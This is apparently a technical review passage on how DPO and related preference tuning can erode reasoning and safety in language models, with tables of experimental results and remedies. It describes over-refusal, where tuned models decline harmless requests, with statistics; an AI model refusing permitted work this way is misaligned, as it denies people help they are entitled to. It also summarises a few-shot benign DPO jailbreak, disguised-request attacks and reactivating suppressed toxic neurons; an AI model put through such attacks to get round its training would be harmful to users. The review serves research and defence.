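Training on text unlike the model's own output can overwrite abilities that the text doesn't exercise. Cheng and colleagues saw this while training their larger base model on the Hong Kong text, before any preference tuning. When they raised the peak learning rate from 1.5e-5 to 5e-5, the model fitted the new text better (training loss fell from 1.66 to 1.52) but lost general knowledge (the benchmark average fell from 68.5 to 67.7).

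If off-policy data caused the losses in preference tuning in the same way, runs on other models' responses should do worst. The DPO results above don't follow that pattern:

| Model | Source of the responses | Beta | Change in GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | Apparently its own solutions | 0.05 | −61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Chosen from a larger model, rejected from itself | 0.5 | −8.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Its own evaluations | 0.2 | −1.7 |
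| Llama 3 8B | Other models' chat responses | 0.01 | +5.8 |

The model whose reasoning dropped most seems to have trained on its own solutions, while the one with a clear gain trained on other models' responses. Beta doesn't explain the results either, since the gain came with the weakest constraint. These runs differ in too many other ways to show that off-policy data is harmless. Jian and colleagues' setup looks particularly risky because the rejected answers came from the policy and the chosen ones from a different kind of model. Training could then lower the training loss by moving the policy away from its usual way of solving problems, whether or not the new solutions were better.

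The results differ more clearly by the subject of the pairs. The two large losses came from training on mathematics pairs, which directly changes the probability of mathematical text. Training on chat pairs mostly changes the probability of other text and may not affect mathematics. But *PORT* also used mathematics pairs and found gains, so the subject can't fully explain the results.

### Lost formats

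Most mathematics tests use a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one. If tuning changes how the model presents its answer, the program may mark correct work as wrong. Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems before and after tuning, but the program can't find the answer in a tenth of the tuned model's correct solutions. The model's score drops to 72%, even though it solves as many problems as before.

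Several of the scores above seem to reflect more than mathematical ability. Before DPO, Qwen3-32B scored 79.8% on GSM8K but 88.4% on MATH-500, which is much harder, and the smaller Qwen3 8B in Qu and colleagues' tests scored 82.2% on GSM8K after SFT alone. The larger model probably solved more of the easy problems than the program counted. Llama-3.2-1B rose from 5.1% to 50.5% after SFT. SFT may have taught it some mathematics, but a tenfold rise suggests that it also learned to finish its answers in a form the program could read.

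Preference tuning can change a model's output format with only a few pairs. In *RoadMapper*, adding 36 pairs that corrected formatting mistakes reduced formatting errors from 8% to 3%. A small number of pairs that happened to favour a different format could presumably increase them.

A model that doesn't stop generating causes a similar problem. Before SFT, Cheng and colleagues' larger model scored nearly 2 points below the official Qwen3 reasoning model. The gap was concentrated in the English MMLU questions, where about 4% of its responses didn't end properly.

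The pattern of losses across tests hints at which kind of damage occurred. If each reasoning step becomes less reliable, scores should fall most on hard problems with many steps. If the output breaks, scores should fall about equally on easy and hard problems. The table shows how much of their original scores Xu and colleagues' two worst-affected models kept after plain DPO.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | GaoKao 2023 |
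|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 79% | 72% | 57% |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 31% | 37% | 27% |

Llama lost more on the harder tests, as we would expect if it had really lost reasoning ability. Qwen2 lost about two thirds of its score on each of the three tests, which looks more like broken output, such as endless repetition or missing final answers. These patterns are only suggestive evidence. On a fourth test, of 272 undergraduate science problems, Llama kept 79% of its score and Qwen2 kept 51%, but both models solved so few of the problems that chance strongly affects these percentages.

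Users are still affected when a model stops following the expected answer format, especially if other software has to read its answers. A short round of training or a better prompt can often restore the format, but restoring lost reasoning may take far more work. In Cheng and colleagues' project, both problems occurred together, and fixing the format recovered only part of the score.

### The safety tax

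Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Training them to refuse harmful requests can weaken their reasoning, a loss called the safety tax.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned reasoning models on examples of safe behaviour and found that the models gave fewer harmful answers but also solved fewer reasoning problems. Reasoning declined much more when the examples showed a refusal after only a brief thought than when they showed long reasoning about the request. But the brief examples also prevented more harmful answers, so choosing the longer ones to preserve reasoning meant giving up some safety.

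One likely cause is that models trained on short refusals learn to reason less on every task. Cheng and colleagues provide indirect evidence, since their SFT data was unrelated to refusals but still cut the larger model's reasoning to a tenth of its length and lowered its scores. If short reasoning is the cause, the loss comes more from the form of the safety examples than from safety itself, and examples with fuller reasoning should reduce it.

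In both studies the damage came from SFT, so neither is direct evidence against DPO, IPO or KTO. SFT raises the probability of every token in an example, including the tokens that end the reasoning early. DPO and IPO only compare two responses, so they reward brevity only if the chosen responses tend to be shorter. Refusal pairs often have this bias, because the chosen response is a short refusal and the rejected one is a long, compliant answer. Preference training on such pairs could cause a similar loss of reasoning. None of the GSM8K results for DPO, IPO and KTO in this section come from refusal training, so they can't show how large that loss would be.

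## When preference tuning weakens safety

Preference tuning can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, even when the training is meant only to make it refuse more. Refusals can also decline when judges reward helpfulness. But developers have used DPO and IPO to make models much harder to misuse, though this sometimes makes the models refuse harmless requests too.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

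Razin and colleagues used DPO on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, to make them refuse more. They trained on 85% (about 370) of 435 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a compliant answer. When both responses refused or both complied, a reward model chose the preferred one.

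After one pass over these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Llama therefore complied with about 245 of the 370 prompts, up from about 95. Refusal rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. The training data included nothing to keep the models helpful, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

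The likely cause is that both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. For example, one prompt asked for an email inviting retired women to join a pyramid scheme. Before training, both of Llama's responses declined and offered other help, in nearly the same words. After training, it wrote the email. Pairs of such similar responses are most prone to likelihood displacement, and here probability shifted from refusals to compliant responses. Picking the winner at random when both responses refused or both complied gave similar results, so the reward model's rankings weren't the cause.

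Fewer than 30% of the pairs could have contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer. This share shrinks as a model gets safer. If a model refuses every harmful prompt 95% of the time, two samples will both be refusals about 90% of the time. A team that samples pairs from a cautious model will therefore collect mostly pairs that provide little information about whether to refuse.

### Three changes that prevented the drop

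Razin and colleagues compared the original run with three others. The first added an SFT term to the DPO loss to penalise the model when the chosen response becomes less likely. The second replaced the models' own responses with SORRY-Bench responses that people had labelled, so that every pair contained one refusal and one compliant answer. The third kept only the 5% of original pairs whose responses were least similar by the length-normalised CHES score.

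| Training run | Learning rate | Chosen log-probability, Gemma | Chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 5e-6 | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| Original pairs with SFT term | 5e-6 | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| Human-labelled pairs | 1e-6 | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| 5% of pairs with lowest CHES scores | 5e-6 | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with SFT term |

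The log-probability columns show the average change during training. In the last run, the chosen responses became much less likely, yet the models refused more often. The probability presumably moved to refusals that were worded differently. Someone watching only the chosen log-probability would have struggled to tell this successful run from the harmful one.

The human-labelled responses came from many different models, so they were off-policy, while the original pairs were on-policy. On-policy responses usually work better for DPO, but here the clear contrast within each pair seems to have mattered more than where the responses came from.

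The comparison isn't perfectly even. The human-labelled run used a learning rate five times lower, which could by itself have reduced the damage. The filtered dataset had only about 18 pairs, so that run probably involved much less training than the others. Less training could explain why refusals didn't fall, but not why they rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, while keeping more made refusals drop again.

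Razin and colleagues also trained on only the pairs with two refusals, and separately on only the pairs with two compliant answers. Refusal rates dropped in both cases, which supports their view that pairs with two responses of the same kind caused the problem.

These are small models from 2024, and the researchers chose the highest learning rate at which training remained stable. Training a larger model at a lower learning rate might do less damage. But the original run took only about a dozen updates, so even a short refusal-training run can do damage.

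### Rewarding helpfulness

Some preference data, such as InstructGPT's, favour helpful answers in general, which can make refusals less common. Developers may also want to reduce needless refusals, such as declining to explain how to "kill" a computer process. Preferences collected for this purpose can teach the model either to recognise harmless requests or to refuse less in general. If the data contain no harmful requests, the loss is the same for both.

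Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) found in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* that DPO on a very small number of harmless-looking preference pairs could make several models comply with harmful requests far more often. Checking a dataset for harmful content is therefore not enough to show that training on it is safe.

### Suppression without removal

A safer model may still be able to produce the harmful output it now avoids. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for this remaining ability inside GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). They made about 24,600 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences and trained the model with DPO to prefer the non-toxic ones. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The original model continued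 "You are such a piece of" with a swear word, while the tuned model continued it with "work" and a compliment.

To see how this happened, Lee and colleagues examined the model's neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, multiplied by an activation that depends on the text so far. Some of these vectors make swear words and insults more likely. DPO left the vectors almost unchanged but reduced their activations. For example, if a neuron's activation drops from 2 to 0.5, it adds a quarter as much of the same vector. When Lee and colleagues reactivated these neurons, the toxic output returned. They concluded that DPO had taught the model to bypass its ability to produce toxic text without removing that ability.

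In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. In each untuned model, they set the activations of selected neurons to their average values after DPO. If weaker activation of toxic neurons explained the improvement, changing those neurons alone should have reproduced most of it. The table gives toxicity scores when they changed the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity, and when they changed every neuron that DPO had moved in a less toxic direction.

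| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | All less toxic neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral and about 3% or less in the other two models. DPO made small changes throughout the network. Just over half of the neurons moved in a less toxic direction and the rest in a more toxic one, leaving a net reduction in toxicity. Changing only the neurons that reduced toxicity reproduced 85% to 121% of DPO's effect. The figure can exceed 100% because this test leaves out the neurons that increased toxicity.

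Yang and colleagues therefore dispute where the suppression happens, but they found that the neurons' vectors barely changed (their cosine similarity before and after DPO was 0.99, where 1 means the same direction). That fits suppression but doesn't prove it, since light fine-tuning can teach a model something new without changing its weights much. Bringing the behaviour back is stronger evidence, but Lee and colleagues did so in only one small, old model, and toxic language is simpler than dangerous instructions.

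Chat models do behave as if harmful abilities remain within reach. In tests from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 3.9% of plain harmful requests in one benchmark and to 38.6% when the requests were disguised. A refusal rate measured only on plain requests would have made this model look much safer than it was. (Its developers used several kinds of training, so the gap isn't evidence about DPO in particular.)

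Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, argue that refusals fail on disguised requests because they rest on surface patterns. They disabled the parts of several chat models that seemed most important for reasoning, then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states. The classifiers could still tell safe answers from unsafe ones almost perfectly, but could no longer tell true answers from false ones. However, even with the models intact, classifiers were right only a little over 60% of the time on true and false answers, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier's success also shows what information a model holds, which may differ from the information that leads it to refuse.

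### Alignment-Weighted DPO

Despite these problems, DPO can make models much safer. Hu and colleagues trained four models to reason about a request before answering it. The models sometimes reasoned correctly that a request was harmful and then helped anyway, or reasoned badly and still gave a safe answer. Such mismatches made up about 15% of the failures. Ordinary DPO treats the reasoning and the answer as one response, so it can't target the faulty part.

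Alignment-Weighted DPO gives each part its own DPO loss:

loss = w_reasoning × DPO loss on the reasoning + w_answer × DPO loss on the answer

An AI judge scores the harmfulness of the reasoning and the answer separately, and each part is weighted by how much its score differs between the chosen and rejected responses. If the reasoning scores differ by 1 point and the answer scores by 4, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so training focuses mostly on the answer.

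The table gives two numbers for each model. The first is the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, averaged across plain requests and 20 ways of disguising them. The second is the MMLU score.

| Model | Safety SFT | Safety SFT with reasoning | DPO | Alignment-Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.0 / 43.8 | 7.6 / 44.1 | 9.1 / 41.5 | 3.4 / 45.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.3 / 52.0 | 7.6 / 51.6 | 1.0 / 50.6 | 0.6 / 48.5 |
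| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2 / 60.5 | 5.4 / 58.9 | 1.0 / 58.0 | 0.8 / 58.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 / 48.3 | 6.6 / 55.4 | 3.8 / 41.5 | 0.9 / 54.7 |

Plain DPO cut harmful answers by about two thirds or more compared with safety SFT on every model. Its main weakness was harmful requests in other languages, which still succeeded 26% of the time on Llama-2 and 13% on Mistral. Weighted DPO reduced these rates to 4% and 2%.

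The advantage of the weighting itself is less certain. Plain DPO appears to have started from the safety SFT model without reasoning examples, so the last two columns differ in more than the loss. Hu and colleagues also compared the two losses on the same data with Llama-3.1-8B and report that theirs was better on safety and MMLU, but the table shows the smallest gap for this model. Mistral's low MMLU score after plain DPO may be a mistake, because the score and its spread across subjects match Llama-2's to two decimal places.

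The choice of training pairs may explain why DPO helped here. Unlike in the refusal experiment, Hu and colleagues kept a pair only if the judge's harmfulness scores for the two responses differed by more than a set threshold, which excludes most pairs of near-identical refusals.

The gains also depended on the learning rate. With Llama-3.2-3B, the weighted method was safest at 1e-6, with 0.6% harmful answers and an MMLU score of 48.5. At 5e-6, harmful answers rose to 6.9% and the MMLU score fell to 26.1, barely above the 25 expected from guessing. At 5e-7, harmful answers were 1.9% and the MMLU score was 50.7, so even the useful settings traded some knowledge for safety. MMLU is the only measure of general ability in these comparisons, so they don't show the effect on multi-step reasoning.

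### Training against an attacker

A fixed set of harmful prompts may not include the disguises that people try later. AdvGame, the method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trains an attacker and a defender together. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request while keeping its meaning. The defender receives only the rewritten request and writes two responses.

An AI judge prefers the more helpful response to a harmless request, and the response that better steers the user towards safe, related information when the request is harmful. The attacker does well when the defender mistakes one kind of request for the other. The researchers did not reward the attacker for every failure by the defender, because the attacker could then win by making the defender write gibberish.

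Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both already tuned for chat, were trained with online versions of DPO and IPO. In the table, lower is better for the first two rows and higher is better for the rest. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests and harmless requests written in the same style. XSTest's harmless requests contain words that sound dangerous.

| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, IPO | Llama, original | Llama, DPO | Llama, IPO |
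|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench (disguised) | 31.6 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 58.6 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| MMLU | 71.8 | 71.8 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| BBH | 68.1 | 64.5 | 62.7 | 71.7 | 71.8 | 71.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 61.3 | 64.4 | 33.6 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 100.0 | 94.4 | 91.6 | 98.8 | 69.9 | 78.8 |
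| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 82.4 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 88.0 | 89.6 |

Both versions made the models far safer and improved their chat scores. HarmBench is the more convincing of the two safety results because the training requests came from WildJailbreak. MMLU scores hardly changed, but Qwen lost 3.6 points on BBH with DPO and 5.4 with IPO. The paper leaves BBH out of its main results and describes general ability as well preserved. This is true of Llama, but it overlooks that Qwen probably lost some reasoning ability.

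The DPO version of Llama still gave harmful answers 42% of the time, down from 49%, on a collection of role-playing prompts that people had used to get around safety training. Both versions were also more vulnerable to attacks that use meaningless strings of characters, which the training didn't cover, than to attacks in readable language.

Much of the improvement didn't require a learning attacker. When the researchers stopped the attacker from improving, the DPO version of Qwen gave harmful answers to 16.6% of the WildJailbreak requests, compared with 8.5% for the full method and 69.6% for the original model. Having the judge score each response separately, instead of comparing the two, had a larger effect, raising the rate to 30.8%. Full training also takes a lot of compute, and each run was allowed up to 48 hours on 16 high-end GPUs.

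### Over-refusal

Over-refusal is a regression in the opposite direction, and the last two rows of the table show that it can improve on one test and worsen on another. After game training with DPO, Llama answered 88% of the harmless XSTest requests, up from 84%, but only 70% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, down from 99%. It had become less likely to refuse because of individual words and more likely to refuse requests written in the style of an attack. A team that tested only on XSTest would have concluded that over-refusal had decreased.

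The researchers suggest that Llama did worse than Qwen here because its attacker was weaker and produced too few difficult harmless requests. IPO preserved more of Llama's willingness to answer than DPO did (79% versus 70%), but less of Qwen's.

A model may give very few harmful answers because it answers few requests of any kind. The same paper tested LifelongSA, a rival safety method, on a closely related Llama model. That model gave harmful answers to only 0.1% of the WildJailbreak requests, but it answered only 11% of the harmless ones and scored 4.4 on Arena-Hard.

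Even a small increase in over-refusal can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful. If training raises the refusal rate on harmful requests from 75% to 95%, the model declines 20 more of them. If it also raises the refusal rate on harmless requests from 1% to 5%, the model declines 396 more of those. That may be worth it if the 20 harmful requests could lead to serious harm, but not if they ask for rude jokes.

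### How little is known about IPO and KTO

Most of this evidence concerns DPO, but two of the experiments also tested IPO. Razin and colleagues repeated their refusal experiment with IPO, and refusals again fell after training on the original pairs but not after training on the filtered ones. In the game training, IPO performed about as well as DPO.

Neither experiment tested IPO with a tight limit on the margin. Razin and colleagues set tau to 0.01, which gives a target margin of 50. The game training used 0.1, which would normally give a target of 5, but the printed loss also multiplies the margin by tau, so the target is again 50 if the code follows the formula. With a target this large, IPO keeps pushing the two responses apart for a long time, much as DPO does. A smaller target might protect refusals better, or it might limit how much safety the model can learn.

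None of the experiments in this section trained a model with KTO. In Janiak and colleagues' safety tests, KTO scored worse than DPO on one model and better on another, which is weak evidence about which method is safer.

KTO's results could depend heavily on how developers label the data. If they label every refusal of a harmful request as desirable, KTO tries to make all of them more likely, including two refusals of the same prompt. If they instead split preference pairs like Razin and colleagues' original ones into desirable and undesirable responses, a refusal would be labeled undesirable for more than 70% of the prompts.

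## Choosing data and settings that limit the damage

Developers can limit the damage by changing the preference pairs, the loss or the training settings, or by averaging the tuned model with an earlier one. None of these remedies protects every ability. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tuned seven models of 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data and measured what each one lost. DPO did less harm than SFT and sometimes restored abilities that SFT had damaged. Changing the training data had mixed effects across abilities. Keeping the whole model close to its starting point reduced forgetting but sacrificed some of the gains from training.

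### Pairs that differ enough

The CHES score can identify pairs whose responses are too alike, and computing it takes one run of the model over the dataset and no training. In the refusal experiment, filtering out these pairs worked better than adding a term to the loss, but Razin and colleagues had to drop at least 85% of the pairs. Their refusal tests of the filter covered only models with 2 and 8 billion parameters.

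A team that already knows which responses are refusals may not need the score. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score higher than mixed pairs, so dropping those pairs should remove many of the examples that filtering by score would remove.

Sometimes similar pairs are exactly what the task needs, however. Ant Group's Ling Team (2025), in *Every FLOP Counts*, corrected its models' formatting with pairs that had the same reasoning but different layouts. Plain DPO could have penalised sound reasoning in the rejected responses, so the team masked the loss to count only the formatting tokens. Scores rose on all seven tests it reports, including from 57.1% to 63.7% on Chinese university entrance questions. (Those percentages fit a test of 91 questions, in which case the gain is six answers.)

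### Responses from the current model

Preference pairs sampled from the current model match what it writes, but a cautious model often refuses a harmful prompt in both responses. If it refuses 95% of the time, 30 samples have a 79% chance of including at least one compliant answer, so sampling more and pairing a refusal with a compliant answer solves much of the problem. This requires more generation and labelling.

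Among problems with known answers, the Ling Team sampled those the model got right roughly 20% to 60% of the time. It used a reward model to pick the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected. Repeating prompts with extra responses made results slightly worse, so it seems better to sample many responses per prompt but keep few pairs from each.

Developers who want to use existing data can have the model rewrite it. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had s1.1-7B, a reasoning model, rewrite safety examples in its own words before training it on them. They discarded rewrites that ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it. The table gives average scores on four reasoning tests and three safety tests. Before safety training, the model scored 57.8 on reasoning and 38.3 on safety.

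| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original wording | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal (brief refusals) | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 (reasoning from safety policies) | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT (structured harm assessment) | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting preserved much more reasoning on two of the three datasets. It reduced safety somewhat with the brief refusals, mainly on disguised requests, where the share of safe answers fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. These runs used SFT on a single 7-billion-parameter model, so they are only indirect evidence about DPO. The tests cut responses off at 5,000 tokens, so some of the lost accuracy may come from unfinished answers.

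Other models' responses can still work well. In *SmolLM3* (2025), Hugging Face built the reasoning half of its preference data with chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. The 3-billion-parameter model improved in mathematics, science and coding after this training. The large gap in quality within each pair may have helped, but Hugging Face did not compare these pairs with pairs from the model itself.

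### Checked reasoning and mixed prompts

Checking only the final answer can turn a badly reasoned solution into a chosen response. Suppose a model gets 77.8% of four-option questions right and guesses whenever it doesn't know. It knows about 70% of the answers and guesses another 7% correctly, so nearly one in ten of its correct answers is a lucky guess. Lucky guesses make up a larger share of the chosen responses in preference pairs, because questions the model always gets right produce no pairs.

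The Ling Team checked mathematics solutions in its SFT data by having language models translate the calculations into Python, then running the code. This tested the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. The same check could screen chosen responses for DPO, but it would require extra generation and reject some sound solutions that don't translate well. The team didn't publish a comparison with and without the check. Step-level preference methods go further by using such checks in the loss itself.

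A dataset also needs prompts for the abilities it might damage. Adding mathematics and code pairs to chat pairs makes the training objective reflect some of the damage to those skills. But mathematics pairs start changing the model at once rather than just preserving its ability, and the worst reasoning losses described earlier came from them. It is therefore safer to add a small share of checked pairs with clear contrasts, or to mix in ordinary SFT examples of correct solutions, than to add every available mathematics pair.

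Safety data needs both harmful prompts, where the chosen response is safe, and harmless prompts, where the chosen response is helpful. Some of the harmless prompts should resemble attacks, because otherwise a model can learn to refuse anything in that style. With KTO, developers should recalculate the label weights after mixing the data.

Mixing in general data doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its abilities. About 60% of the preference data in Thede and colleagues' study was general rather than legal or medical, and they still measured some losses. The mix can also lack examples of an ability that nobody thought to include. Hugging Face's preference data for SmolLM3 contained nothing longer than 24,000 tokens, and the tuned model did worse on long documents.

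### Adding a term for the chosen response

DPO's loss doesn't register a fall in the chosen response's probability if the rejected response falls further. An added likelihood term does:

loss = DPO loss − alpha × log pi(y_w|x) / (number of tokens in y_w)

This is the SFT loss on the chosen response, averaged over its tokens and weighted by alpha. The table applies it to the pair from the DPO example, assuming a ten-token chosen response, a beta of 0.1 and an alpha of 1.

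| Policy | Log-probabilities, chosen and rejected | DPO loss | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 and −19 | 0.693 | 2.0 | 2.693 |
| Chosen response less likely | −21 and −25 | 0.474 | 2.1 | 2.574 |
| Chosen response more likely | −19 and −23 | 0.474 | 1.9 | 2.374 |

The two trained policies have the same DPO loss, but the added term gives a lower total loss to the one that makes the chosen response more likely. The other policy's total loss is still lower than the starting model's unless alpha is above about 2.2. At the usual weight, the term therefore discourages displacement but doesn't rule it out.

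When the loss divides by the length of the chosen response, longer responses need a larger alpha. If the chosen response had 300 tokens, the same fall in its log-probability would add only 0.003 to the total, and alpha would have to exceed 66. Some versions of the loss don't divide by length, so the threshold is 0.22 for any length. Developers should check which version their trainer uses before copying a weight from a paper.

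### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

The best-known results with this term come from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which trained Llama-2-70B-Chat in rounds. In each round on GSM8K, the model wrote 30 solutions to every training problem, and a program compared the final answers with the correct ones. The researchers formed up to ten pairs of right and wrong solutions per problem, trained the model on them with alpha at 1, and used the new model to write the next round's solutions.

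The table shows results on GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). Plain DPO used the same pairs as the first round.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| Plain DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| DPO with added term, first round | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| DPO with added term, last round | 81.6 | 20.8 | 86.7 |

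The added term made a large difference on the two mathematics tests, but its two-point advantage on ARC-Challenge in the first round could be due to chance. Running SFT on the chosen solutions first did not replace the term, since plain DPO then lowered the SFT model's MATH score from 16.8 to 10.5, well below the original model's. With the term, the chosen solutions became more likely during training instead of less likely.

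New solutions helped more than extra pairs. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised the GSM8K score only to 74.8, while a second round with new solutions raised it to 78.0. Later gains were smaller, and the fourth round added half a point. As the model improved, it also gave fewer wrong answers, which reduced the number of good pairs. On ARC, that number fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000.

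The experiments show that DPO can improve the skill it trains on. They don't test chat quality, safety or other skills, so they can't show whether the term protects abilities outside the training data. The method also needs problems with known answers. Pang and colleagues add that the term may be unnecessary when the responses come from other models.

### What later work says about the term

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends this combination for reasoning, on the grounds that plain DPO can teach a model to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones without teaching it to write correct ones. Its setting for Hugging Face's TRL library gives the DPO and SFT losses a weight of 1 each. The Ling Team gave the SFT loss a weight of only 0.05. In the ten-token example, that is too little to make the displaced policy's total loss higher than the starting model's, with or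 without division by length. Mathematics scores mostly held or rose after the team's DPO stages, but there was no run without the SFT term for comparison.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, are more critical of the added term. Its push doesn't fade as the margin grows, as DPO's does, so it can come to dominate training. They calculate that with beta at 0.1 and alpha at 1, the term's push on the chosen response is at least ten times DPO's. This holds only if the term isn't divided by the response's length. If it is, its push on a 300-token response is about a fifteenth of DPO's at the start of training.

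They also trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. The added term pushed the probability of the chosen responses towards 100% and moved the model far from the reference model. Nobody would train a production model this way, but the run shows that a model trained too long with this term memorises the chosen responses, including their faults.

### DPO-Positive

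DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* (2024), adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

loss = −log sigma(beta × (margin − lambda × max(0, −log-ratio of y_w)))

In the worked example, the margin is 5 and the chosen response's log-ratio is −1. With lambda at 5, the penalty cancels the whole margin and the loss returns to its starting value of 0.693. With lambda at 20, the loss rises to 1.701. If the chosen response's log-ratio is positive, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's.

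A policy can still offset the penalty by making the rejected response even less likely. If the rejected response's log-ratio fell to −21, the margin would be 20 and the loss with lambda at 5 would be only 0.201, even though the chosen response would still be less likely than before. Cho and colleagues make the same objection. In a toy task with four possible responses per prompt, DPO-Positive stopped the chosen responses from losing probability but sometimes made responses outside the dataset more likely.

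Their run with the small Qwen model was more favourable to DPO-Positive, which made the chosen responses more likely and stayed close to the reference model. In a separate experiment, they trained the same model on reasoning pairs and tested it on GSM8K. DPO-Positive scored 29.0, DPO 27.5, DPO with the likelihood term 26.9, and their own method, Bounded DPO, 30.0. They ran each method once, and differences this small could be due to chance. Scores on instruction following with a 7-billion-parameter model were similarly close, so these tests don't show which loss is best.

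(The abbreviation DPOP usually means DPO-Positive, but *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses it for a different method, which penalises a response generated by the reference model.)

### Training settings and early stopping

Settings that keep the policy closer to the reference model also tend to reduce the gain in preference quality. One pass over the data, with a short search over beta and the learning rate, is a sensible starting point. Pang and colleagues tried four values of beta and chose 0.1 for GSM8K, with a learning rate of 7e-7 for their 70-billion-parameter model.

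Penalising length is risky if reasoning matters. The Ling Team found that a length penalty shortened responses but gave worse results than plain DPO, especially in mathematics and code, probably because hard problems need long solutions. This fits R-DPO's large drop on GSM8K with Llama 3 8B, though not its result with Qwen3 8B.

Early stopping means keeping a checkpoint from before the damage occurs. It is one of the simplest remedies because it doesn't change the loss or the data:

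1. Score the starting model on a held-out set for each ability that must survive, such as mathematics, code and refusals.
2. Save several checkpoints during the first pass.
3. Score each checkpoint on the same sets and rule out those that have lost more than an agreed amount.
4. Choose the checkpoint with the best preference quality from the rest.

Choosing an earlier checkpoint requires extra testing and gives up any preference gain from later in the run. Pang and colleagues used 1,000 held-out problems to choose their GSM8K checkpoints. At a score of 75%, the standard error on a set that size is about 1.4 points, so a drop of a point or two may be noise.

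Their held-out problems measured the skill they were training, which is a good way to find the best mathematics model but wouldn't reveal damage to other skills. Early stopping can protect only the abilities that are tested. After Thede and colleagues trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data, it scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro but 16.4% lower on robustness across languages, a loss that a team tracking only MMLU-Pro would have missed.

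Developers who train in rounds must also decide whether to update the reference model. Pang and colleagues used the model from the previous round as the reference, which let the policy keep improving. But changes then accumulate from one round to the next, as they do when IPO is trained in rounds. Developers can track the total drift by also logging the KL divergence from the original model. Online IPO needs the same check if its reference model changes.

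### Averaging the weights

After training, developers can average the tuned model's parameters with those of an earlier version:

averaged weights = w × tuned weights + (1 − w) × earlier weights

A team can average the parameters of the tuned model with those of an earlier version, giving the tuned model weight w and the earlier version weight 1 − w. Both models must have the same architecture, and in practice the tuned model should have been trained from the earlier one. With w at 0.9, each parameter keeps 90% of its change since the earlier version. The hope is that, as w is lowered, the model regains lost abilities faster than it loses new ones. Averaging requires no further training, so the team can try several values of w and test each result.

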